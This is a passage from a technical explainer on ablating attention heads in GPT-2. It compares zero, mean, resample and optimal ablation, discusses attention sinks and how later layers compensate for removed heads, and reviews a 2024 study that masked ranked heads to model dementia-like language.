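$$\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)+(1-\xi_h)\,a_h$$

so that a mask value of 0 now puts $a_h$ in place of the head's output. The four methods differ only in $a_h$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & a_h=0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & a_h=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\,[\mathrm{Att}_h(x')]\\
\text{resample:}\quad & a_h=\mathrm{Att}_h(x'),\quad x'\sim D\\
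\text{optimal:}\quad & a_h=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p_{h\leftarrow a}(x)\bigr)\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $D$ is a reference dataset, and $x'$ is a text drawn from it at random. The full model's prediction is $p(x)$, and $p_{h\leftarrow a}(x)$ is its prediction with the output of head $h$ set to $a$. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the second prediction is from the first. It is 0 if they are identical and has the same units as log perplexity.

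| Replacement | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | How well does the model predict with nothing at all from this head? | No extra data or runs |
| Mean | How much does the variation in the head's output matter? | One pass over the reference dataset for all heads |
| Resample | What happens if the head passes on information about a different text? | An extra run per text, and several draws to reduce noise |
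| Optimal | How well could the model do if the head passed on nothing about this text? | Training a constant for every head or set of heads |

For heads E and F, resampling would raise log perplexity by an average of 0.0004 and 0.04, twice as much as using the mean, because two random outputs differ from each other more than either differs from the average. The optimal constant would be the mean. Both results hold only because the invented loss is quadratic, and GPT-2's response to a head is much less regular.

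A third hypothetical head outputs 0 on three quarters of texts and 8 on the rest. A unit in a later layer switches on when it receives more than 1, and log perplexity rises by 0.4 on any text where the unit is wrongly on or off. Replacing the head's output with its mean of 2, a value it never produces, would switch the unit on for every text. That is wrong for three quarters of them, so log perplexity would rise by 0.30 on average. Resampling would raise it by 0.15, and zero by only 0.10, which is the smallest rise any constant can give. Replacing a head's output with its mean can therefore raise perplexity more than replacing it with zero.

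The 2019 gradient score estimates the effect of zeroing, so a ranking based on it can also overrate steady heads. A version for mean ablation subtracts the average output $\bar a_h$ first:

$$I_h^{\text{mean}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\bigl(\mathrm{Att}_h(x)-\bar a_h\bigr)^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

For a head like E, the difference in brackets is close to zero on every text, and so is the score. Computing the averages takes one extra forward pass.

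### Choosing the reference dataset

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, using sentences like the one about Mary and John that Zhang and Wang also used. The task is to name the person mentioned only once, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, including backup heads that take over when other heads are switched off. To test whether a set of heads was enough for the task, they mean-ablated all the others and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name.

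Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Every sentence in the task itself repeats one of its two names, so a head that signals a repeated name has much the same output each time. An average over task sentences would keep that signal, and the head would look unimportant even if the task depended on it. The three-name sentences don't repeat a name, so their average doesn't contain the signal.

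They also computed a separate average for each of their 15 sentence templates. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have removed grammatical information they wanted to keep.

A steady output can thus be useless or essential, depending on the reference dataset. A head that only signals that some name should come next would have a similar output in both kinds of sentence, so this test would miss it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation for researchers who want to include such heads, and mean ablation for those who assume that a name comes next.

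Miller and colleagues also repeated the test of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues had reported that these heads preserved 87% of the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. This percentage was systematically lower with resampling than with means, and it rose with the number of sentences averaged. The original study had averaged about seven per template. Some combinations of choices gave results above 100% or below 0%.

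Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct answer is known. One transformer calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing destroys it and the network fails. Three search methods had looked flawed when earlier researchers compared the methods' results with the connections needed under zeroing, but all three were perfect when Miller and colleagues compared them with the connections needed under resampling.

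For a masking curve on general text, it is natural to average each head's output over general text too, because those averages keep only what the head outputs regardless of subject. Averaging over a narrower dataset can hide important heads. For example, if a researcher ranked GPT-2's heads on descriptions of one picture and averaged over the same descriptions, a head that carries the picture's subject matter could look dispensable because its output would stay close to the average.

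### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, wanted a replacement whose effect reflects only the loss of information. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the text that later layers would have used. Spoofing adds misleading information that makes the model treat the text as a different one or that conflicts with what other heads pass on.

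Their example is a classifier that sees one of two inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component carried no information, the best prediction would be a probability of 0.5 for each label, giving a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the component's output is instead replaced with its output for the other input, the model gives the right label a probability of 0 and the loss is infinite. The component is equally useful in both cases, so the infinite loss exaggerates its usefulness.

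The argument for the optimal constant is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when a constant $a$ replaces the component's output. The loss from zeroing is $g(0)$, the loss from mean ablation is $g$ at the mean, and the loss from resampling is an average of $g$ over random outputs. None of them can be lower than the minimum of $g$:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{a}[g(a)]\ \ge\ \min_a g(a)=\Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

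None of the four replacements depends on the text being processed, so each removes all the information the component carried about that text. If zeroing raises the loss by more than the optimal constant does, the lost information can't explain the difference, which Li and Janson attribute to spoofing.

This doesn't prove that the optimal constant avoids spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component may always convey something definite, in which case no constant is neutral, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is best read as an upper limit on how much losing the information hurts performance.

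They tested the methods on the name task with GPT-2 small, removing each of its 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks alone. There is no formula for the best constant, so they started from the mean and improved it with gradient descent. They also tried a replacement made for this task, the component's output on the same sentence with different names. In the table, the loss is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions:

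| Replacement | Average rise in loss | Optimal rise as a share of this rise (median component) | Rank correlation with different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Different names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, resampling did almost six times as much, and the mean did three times as much. If the argument above is right, about 89% of the damage from zeroing did not come from lost information. The gap in average damage is even larger, a factor of 17 for zeroing, probably because a few components dominate the averages. One of these may be the first feed-forward network, the only feed-forward network whose removal alone seriously harmed the task in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

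The last column matters more for rankings, because inflating every component's score by the same factor would leave the order unchanged. Zeroing's ranking agreed much less than the others did with the ranking from different names. That ranking is a reasonable yardstick, though not the truth, because changing only the names leaves little room for confusion.

Li and Janson also ablated many components at once, which is closer to how a masking curve is made. They searched for the best sets of connections between components, keeping about 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 and ablating the rest. With optimal constants, the loss was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Resampling did much better on a second task, where all sentences had the same template. Ordinary texts don't share a template, so resampling whole heads probably causes a lot of spoofing on them.

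In GPT-2 XL, constants could replace the output of every attention layer from about layer 35 of 48 onwards, at the position where the model makes its prediction, and the predictions stayed within 0.01 of the full model's. Those layers contain roughly 300 of the model's 1,200 heads. By about layer 35, the model seems to have moved nearly all the information it needs to the prediction position.

A trained constant might make the model do things it did not do before, as fine-tuning would. Li and Janson checked this with random sets of connections about the same size as the best ones. On the name task, the random sets had an average loss of 2.72 with optimal constants, compared with 0.18 for the best set. They trained these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller test suggested that more training would not have helped the random sets much. So the constants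 alone can't produce the behaviour, but they may still have smaller effects.

Computing a masking curve with optimal ablation takes a lot of compute because the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are off. A researcher would have to retrain the constants after every step and then measure log perplexity on held-out text. If the constants are trained to minimise log perplexity directly, they can make the model's predictions better than the original's, and a useful head might then seem harmful. Training them to match the full model's predictions avoids rewarding such improvements.

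### Attention sinks and steady outputs

Many of GPT-2's heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured it in the smallest model on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11 of 12, an average of 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the text went to the first position.

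They traced the sink to three parts of the model:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. The first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few extremely large numbers.
2. In later layers, the key matrices turn those numbers into a key that points in a particular direction.
3. Each head adds a learned constant, the query bias, to all its queries. It points in a similar direction, so the first position gets a high score from every token.

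When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first token the position vector of the second, its share of attention fell from 56% to 2%. Setting the query bias to zero instead lowered it to 25%. Erasing the first token's word vector but keeping its position vector changed nothing. This attention sink therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the word.

Attending mostly to the first position can produce a steady output because that position can attend only to itself, so its value depends only on the first token and its position. If every text starts with the same special token, the value is identical every time. Suppose a head gives the first position a weight of 0.9 and the value there is 5, while the values elsewhere average between −1 and 1. The output is then always between 4.4 and 4.6, much like that of head E.

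But if the value at the first position is 0.1, the output is between −0.01 and 0.19, and zeroing the head barely disturbs later layers. Such small values may be common, since *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests identifying sinks by a large attention weight combined with a small value. So an attention map alone can't show whether zeroing will exaggerate a head's importance. A better check is to compare the size of the head's average output with how much the output typically varies around that average.

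GPT-2 has another source of steady output that does not depend on sinks. Each head adds a learned constant $b$ to all its values, and because the attention weights $w_j$ sum to 1, this constant passes through unchanged:

$$\sum_j w_j\,(v_j+b)=\sum_j w_j\,v_j+b$$

Zeroing the head removes $b$ as well, although it carries no information about the text.

A head with a strong sink can still affect the model's predictions. In the weekday sentences, Gould and colleagues found that head 9.1 pushes the model towards predicting the day after the one mentioned. The head gave only 21% of its attention to the mentioned day and much more to the first token. When they forced all its attention onto the mentioned day, the model's predictions improved.

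Li and Janson left every component's output at the first position unchanged, even when zeroing, because their texts all began with the same padding token. An ordinary head mask also zeroes the head's output at that position. In the first layers, this changes a vector that most later heads attend to strongly, which might be one reason early heads can rank so high under zeroing.

### The case for zeros

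Zeroing needs no reference dataset or training, so two researchers with the same model and text get the same result. It also gives the same predictions as pruning the head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zeros for this reason, as a deliberately harsh test of switching a group of heads off completely. In preliminary experiments for that paper, mean ablation often showed little difference between groups of heads.

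The link to pruning is weaker than it looks, though. GPT-2 already adds a constant vector in each attention layer, and an engineer can add the pruned heads' average outputs to it:

$$b'_{\text{layer}}=b_{\text{layer}}+\sum_{h\ \text{pruned}}a_h$$

The resulting model is just as small and fast, and it gives the same predictions as mean ablation with one average for all positions. The same correction works with optimal constants. Zeroing is the right test for pruning without this correction, but an engineer who wants the best small model has little reason to omit the correction.

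In some experiments, the choice between zeros and means made little difference. School mathematics scores fell by 40.6 points when Bair and colleagues replaced the outputs of their five mathematics heads with zeros, and by 36.3 points when they used means.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed individual numbers from the heads' results before the output projection. They picked half of these numbers at random in two language models and measured the loss, which for these models is log perplexity:

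| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Most common value | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Resample, three versions | 4.26–4.89 | 4.52–5.88 |

Replacing with zero and replacing with the mean gave similar results because most of the numbers in the heads' outputs vary around zero. Resampling did far worse, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacements from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which differ a lot from the test text. They also removed numbers from all heads at once, so a few heads with large steady outputs would barely affect the total. Such heads matter much more in a ranking, where each head gets its own score.

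The choice of replacement may also matter more as more of the model is removed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes sets of connections in newer models that can do a task when all other connections carry values from an altered prompt. With mean ablation instead, accuracy was still 0.92 for one set in a Llama model but fell to 0 for sets in another Llama model and in Gemma. The results across its experiments are consistent with the replacement mattering more when more connections are ablated. If so, masking curves made with zeros and with means could look much the same when few heads are masked but differ considerably when many are.

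Mean ablation takes so little compute that a researcher can plot perplexity curves for both mean and zero ablation. The 2024 experiment on four sizes of GPT-2 replaced head outputs only with zeros, so some of the rise in perplexity may come from removing output that stays roughly the same across inputs.

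## From 2022: how later layers compensate for a removed head

Zeroing a head can exaggerate how much GPT-2 depends on it, but compensation has the opposite effect. When a head is removed, some later layers change their output in a way that replaces part of its contribution. Log perplexity then rises by less than the head was contributing, so the head looks less important than it is in the intact model.

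### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues came across compensation while studying the name task in GPT-2 small. Three heads, which they call name movers, attend to the right name and copy it into the prediction. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, the researchers mean-ablated all three at once. The gap between the two names' logits (the raw scores before the softmax) shrank by only 5%.

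They then looked for the heads that now influenced the prediction most directly and called the top eight "backup heads". In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the last two copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads take over. On the paper's sentences, removing the name movers lowered the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact model shrank the gap by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 that the backup heads had added, which suggests that other components also compensate when the backup heads can't respond.

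### Direct and total effect

GPT-2 computes its logits by normalising the final residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix. The residual stream is the sum of every component's output, so if we hold the normalisation scale fixed, each logit is also a sum with one term per component. A head's direct effect is its term in that sum, usually taken from the logit of the correct next token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers remove the head and let every later layer recompute.

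Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation as the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{compensation}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_h$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Compensation is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.7 instead, compensation is −0.2, which means later layers also contributed less to the logit without the head.

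Removing heads one at a time measures each head's total effect. The 2019 gradient score estimates the same effect, because the gradient passes back through all the later layers. Both methods therefore rank heads by the effect that remains after later layers compensate.

### Removing whole attention layers

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one to be completed with an athlete's sport, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on other statements and measured the total effect. They removed whole attention layers, not single heads.

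For most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer deletes its direct contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. The two measures were well correlated only in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues found two causes. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward networks, which often lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

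Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, since a model that loses random values during training might learn to compensate for missing ones. But Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout, so compensation must have at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor models that can compensate for the damage.

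They also warn against choosing components to ablate by total effect, because that measure doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works. A ranking by total effect is still somewhat informative, since compensation is usually incomplete.

### Single heads on general text

Experiments on whole layers and factual statements differ greatly from masking one head on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda came much closer to the latter in their experiments on seven models, including GPT-2 small, medium and large. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

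In every model, later layers partly compensated for the removal of many heads. Removing a head in an early layer often did more damage than the head's direct effect alone. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one separately therefore tends to place early heads higher relative to late ones than ranking by direct effect does.

Compensation also varied widely from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism or simple rule can explain all this, but they identify two contributors.

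One is the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $s$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the scale falls to $s'$ and all remaining contributions grow. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale falls so that $s/s'=1.02$, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%.

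This kind of compensation does not necessarily lower log perplexity. A smaller scale enlarges the differences between all logits, so the model becomes more confident. This lowers log perplexity if the correct token already has the highest logit, but can raise it otherwise.

The other contributor is a small number of neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, that erase part of what earlier heads wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But different neurons compensate in different texts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated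 most on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't prevent compensation by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

### Spare parts or constant opposition

The term "backup head" suggests a spare that starts working when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components respond to the earlier signal all the time, and that ablation merely makes this visible. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of an earlier component's signal, from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the answer:

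$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution changes roughly linearly with the earlier signal, whereas a spare's contribution would stay flat until the signal dropped below some level. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the later component contributes more as the earlier signal gets weaker. In a true-or-false task with four newer models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes.

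Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the backup heads contributed more with each of the three name movers removed. But the linear relationship holds only between −1 and 1, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that zeroing can push a signal outside that range.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response in GPT-2 XL. They ranked the heads that retrieve the right name by the size of their direct effect, then zeroed them in order, largest first. With ten heads zeroed, compensation amounted to 0.97 logits, about a fifth of the intact model's logit gap between the two names. Heads that normally lower the right name's logit did so less, which accounted for 0.32 of this, while all other heads and feed-forward networks contributed 0.51 and normalisation the rest. As more heads were removed, the lost direct effects eventually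 added up to more than the intact model's gap, yet the right name still had the higher logit on average.

Compensation may also depend on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits from Pythia models, the smallest model (410 million parameters) compensated fully, while the largest (12 billion) still lost 0.38 logits. If GPT-2 followed the same trend, masking heads with the same direct contribution would do more damage in XL than in small, but Gupta and colleagues tested only XL from the GPT-2 family.

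### Two heads, either of which is enough

The invented heads A and B both ranked at the bottom because either could stand in for the other. In a similar pair, a later head compensates for an earlier one. Head P adds 2 to the logit of the right name. Head Q, in a later layer, adds whatever is missing from 2. With mask values $\xi_P$ and $\xi_Q$, the right name's logit is

$$z=2\xi_P+\xi_Q\,(2-2\xi_P)$$

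Suppose the only alternative is a wrong name with a logit of 0:

| Heads on | From P | From Q | Logit | Probability of the right name | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Q only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| P only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both raises log perplexity by 0.57 and perplexity by 76%. P's direct effect of 2 is at least evidence that P does something. Q's direct effect, total effect and gradient score are all 0, as they would be for a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any score that measures one head at a time in the intact model.

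Q responds linearly to P, so the problem doesn't depend on whether backup heads activate only after a removal or always counteract other heads. Real backup heads aren't completely dormant, but the pattern is the same. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

### Removing groups of induction heads

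Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, they make B more likely. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used them to test groups of heads in several models. To build the map, Wang compared the directions each head writes to the residual stream with the directions later heads read, using only the weights. Wang then grouped the heads with strong connections, and one group contains most of the strongest induction heads.

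The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can't predict the first block but can copy the second, so the difference in log perplexity between the blocks measures copying. In GPT-2 small, log perplexity was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second. The table shows how much of this difference disappeared after mean ablation:

| Heads removed | Small | Medium | Large |
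|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest induction heads | 60.8% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Group without these heads | 72.9% | 75.4% | 102.0% |
| Whole group | 94.7% | 93.4% | 108.5% |
| Random heads, matched by layer | 2.9% | 2.0% | 20.3% |
| Random heads from outside the group | 2.4% | 2.0% | 23.9% |
| *Size of the whole group* | *30 of 144* | *47 of 384* | *184 of 720* |

In GPT-2 medium, removing the five strongest induction heads barely affected copying. Removing the whole group nearly abolished it, while removing random sets as large as the whole group did almost nothing. The result for GPT-2 large is harder to interpret because the group contains a quarter of all heads, removing random sets of that size also did damage, and removing the group raised log perplexity on ordinary text by 4.8.

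Wang interprets the small effects of ablating the five heads in GPT-2 medium and large as compensation. But the experiment didn't measure the other heads' contributions before and after ablation, so those heads may already have been doing much of the copying. The five heads were also chosen by their attention patterns, not their effects, and they make up 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in large. The results therefore don't contradict the trend in the Pythia models.

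The group in GPT-2 small also shows that removing heads together can do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects. One head in the group attends to the previous token, which gives the induction heads information they need. Removing that head alone destroyed 1.9% of copying, and removing the 24 other heads outside the top five destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum, as with P and Q. But removing the whole group destroyed 94.7%, much less than the sum of the 72.9% for these 25 heads and the 60.8% for the five induction heads. Heads that work in sequence would produce this smaller combined effect, because once removing some of them has disrupted the sequence, removing others does little further harm.

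Log perplexity on ordinary text is also a poor indicator of damage to copying. Removing the five induction heads from GPT-2 small destroyed most of its ability to copy but raised this log perplexity by only 0.09.

### Ranking again after each removal

A ranking made on the intact model goes out of date as soon as masking starts. Suppose a model contains P, Q and two independent heads, R and T, whose removal raises log perplexity by 0.10 and 0.30. If a researcher masks the least important heads first, a fixed ranking removes P and Q before the others. Measuring every remaining head again after each step avoids this:

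| Heads masked | Fixed ranking | Rise in log perplexity | New ranking at each step | Rise in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0 | P | 0 |
| 2 | P, Q | 0.57 | P, R | 0.10 |
| 3 | P, Q, R | 0.67 | P, R, T | 0.40 |
| 4 | P, Q, R, T | 0.97 | P, R, T, Q | 0.97 |

With the fixed ranking, perplexity jumps early, although the model could have lost two heads with almost no increase. A sudden rise in a masking curve can therefore mean that the latest step removed the last head able to perform some function, even if that head had a very low score.

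Re-ranking works less well when the most important heads are removed first. It would remove T and then R, causing a rise of 0.40, while removing P and Q would cause a rise of 0.57. Neither P nor Q looks important until the other is gone, so a search that removes one head at a time would not start with them. Jointly fitted gates can avoid this problem because they evaluate sets of heads. Re-ranking can still make a large difference in practice, as it did in Bair and colleagues' greedy search for the heads behind swearing on request.

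Measuring every remaining head after each removal takes 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 runs through the test text for GPT-2 small and 720,600 for XL, because the number of runs grows with the square of the number of heads. Gong and colleagues tested every head of GPT-2 small once on 48 prompts in 2.9 seconds, and every head of medium in 19 seconds, on a single graphics processor. At that speed, re-ranking until no heads remain would take about three and a half minutes for small and an hour for medium. Measuring log perplexity precisely would require more text and take longer. With gradient scores, XL needs only 1,200 forward and 1,200 backward passes over the text. Re-ranking after every 10% of heads, as altsoph's script does, takes even less compute.

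A more targeted check is to remove a set of heads and see which of the others become more important. Gong and colleagues score each remaining head by how much its effect on the model's predictions grows after the removal. When they removed the three name movers, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model, 60% for testing each head alone, and 50% for chance. The figure was only about 40% when they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method finds substitutes for the particular heads removed. It tests every head only twice, which takes 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small, but the researcher has to choose the starting set. In the invented example, a researcher would find Q this way only if they already had a reason to remove P.

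## 2024: masking ranked heads in four sizes of GPT-2

In *Too Big to Fail* (2024), Li, Sheng and colleagues ranked the heads in all four sizes of GPT-2, masked more and more of them, and measured log perplexity. The smallest model got steadily worse from the start. The two largest barely changed until 40 to 50% of their heads were masked, then quickly got worse. The researchers were studying dementia rather than pruning or the function of particular heads, which explains some of their unusual design choices.

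People with Alzheimer's disease have trouble finding words, and they tend to overuse pronouns and repeat themselves. In a common test, patients describe "Cookie Theft", a drawing of two children stealing cookies. Li and colleagues wanted to damage GPT-2 so that its errors would resemble these speech problems, and then use the damaged model to tell patients' descriptions from those of healthy people.

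Li and colleagues also asked whether larger language models have something similar to *cognitive reserve*, an idea from brain research, and they called the model version artificial neural reserve. *Brain resilience to targeted attack of resting BOLD networks* gives a consensus definition of cognitive reserve as a property of the brain that allows better performance than expected from the amount of ageing, injury or disease. Li and colleagues cite a study in which up to 25% of older people without signs of impairment had brains that met all the criteria for Alzheimer's disease.

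### GPT-D, the forerunner

The classification method compares the perplexities of two models on the same transcript. According to *A Tale of Two Perplexities* (2020), Wankerl and colleagues developed it, training one model on healthy speakers and the other on patients. But there are few transcripts from patients, so the patient model has little training data. In *GPT-D* (2022), Li, Knopman and colleagues replaced the patient model with a damaged copy of GPT-2 small, which needs no further training.

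They damaged the copy by setting half of the value parameters in certain layers to zero. Each of the twelve layers could be damaged or intact, and they tried all 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. They also tried a much shorter search that damaged the first layer, then the first two, and so on. In both searches, they chose the best pattern on 108 training transcripts and tested it on 48 others.

On a single split of the data, the short search's best pattern, which damaged the first nine layers, classified 85% of speakers correctly from the test transcripts, compared with 75% for the best of the 4,096 combinations. The 85% was probably lucky, because when the researchers split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, average accuracy was 68% for the short search and 71% for the long one.

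*GPT-D* also checks the text that the damaged model writes. With the nine-layer pattern, the share of distinct words fell from 72% to 50%, and the words were more common on average. Both changes also occur in dementia. A pattern chosen on picture descriptions correctly classified 72% of speakers in interviews about other subjects, compared with 63% for BERT fine-tuned on the same descriptions.

The researchers don't make clear exactly which parameters they zeroed. They once say it was the first half of the columns in the value matrix, and elsewhere say it was half of each head. GPT-2 stores the heads side by side in this matrix, with 64 columns each, so the first 384 of its 768 columns belong to heads 0 to 5. Zeroing those columns would switch off six whole heads per layer, apart from the constants added to their values. Across nine layers, that would be 54 of the model's 144 heads.

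### How Li and colleagues ranked and masked the heads

The 2024 experiment replaced the search through layers with a ranking of heads. It used ADReSS, the public set of "Cookie Theft" descriptions that also supplied the 108 training and 48 test transcripts in 2022. Half of the speakers in each part have dementia, and the two groups are matched by age and gender. For each size of GPT-2, Li and colleagues did the following:

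1. They fine-tuned the model to predict the next word in the 108 training transcripts.
2. They ranked all heads by what they call "gradient changes" during fine-tuning.
3. They masked n% of the heads, taking n/2% from the top of the ranking and n/2% from the bottom, and then increased n.
4. At each step they measured log perplexity on descriptions of the same picture by people in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed high school graduates from the class of 1957. They used only the 73 participants who had remained cognitively healthy.
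5. They also used the masked model, paired with the original, to classify the 48 test speakers.

The Wisconsin descriptions are held-out text, but they all describe the same picture, so the curves are weak evidence of how well GPT-2 would predict other text with the same heads masked.

Li and colleagues masked heads from both ends of the ranking to imitate two kinds of change in the language of people with dementia. They expected the top heads to matter for the content of the picture, and patients mention fewer of the relevant details. They thought the bottom heads might carry subtle features of language that differ between patients and healthy speakers. With the ranking, they also would not need to test thousands of masks, which they had done in 2022.

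For comparison, they also damaged GPT-2's embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the residual stream vector. They zeroed its columns from right to left, which removes part of every token's representation. In 2022 they had zeroed half of the rows instead, which deletes whole tokens, and classification was close to chance.

### Details missing from the paper

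The paper leaves out several details needed to repeat the experiment. Li and colleagues have published their code, which may supply some of them.

The most important missing detail is the definition of the score. "Gradient changes" could refer to any of the three scores that a fine-tuning run can produce. Li and colleagues say their masking strategy is similar to Michel and colleagues', which suggests mask gradients, but they give no formula. They also don't say whether they normalised the scores by layer or when in training they collected the gradients.

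Their appendix also ranks every head, from 0 to 143 in the smallest model, without stating whether 0 is the most or the least important. Two hints suggest it is the most important. The first is that altsoph's script, which is based on Hugging Face's code, numbers the heads that way. The second is that zeroing heads 0.8 and 11.0 of GPT-2 small did unusually large damage on the weekday sentences, and the appendix gives these heads ranks 9 and 6. The second is weak evidence because the tasks are different.

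It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues masked the original or the fine-tuned models. They refer several times to masking "pre-trained" models, so they probably used fine-tuning only to rank the heads, then masked heads in the original models. In that case, the experiment relies on the original and fine-tuned models depending on the same heads, which they did not check.

Finally, they do not give the base of the logarithm. Their chart of head masking runs up to 100% of heads, yet the highest label on its vertical axis is 3. With natural logarithms, 3 is a perplexity of 20 and even 4 is only 55, which seems too low for GPT-2 with no heads. In base 10, 3 is a perplexity of 1,000, which is more plausible. The base doesn't affect the shape of the curves, but it does affect how bad the damage looks. A rise of 1 multiplies perplexity by 2.7 with natural logarithms and by 10 in base 10.

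### The masking curves

Li and colleagues fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to each model's log perplexity. The table shows r², the share of the variation that each fit accounts for:

| GPT-2 size | Straight line | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.99 | Fit failed |
| Medium | 0.89 | Fit failed |
| Large | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| XL | 0.83 | 0.99 |

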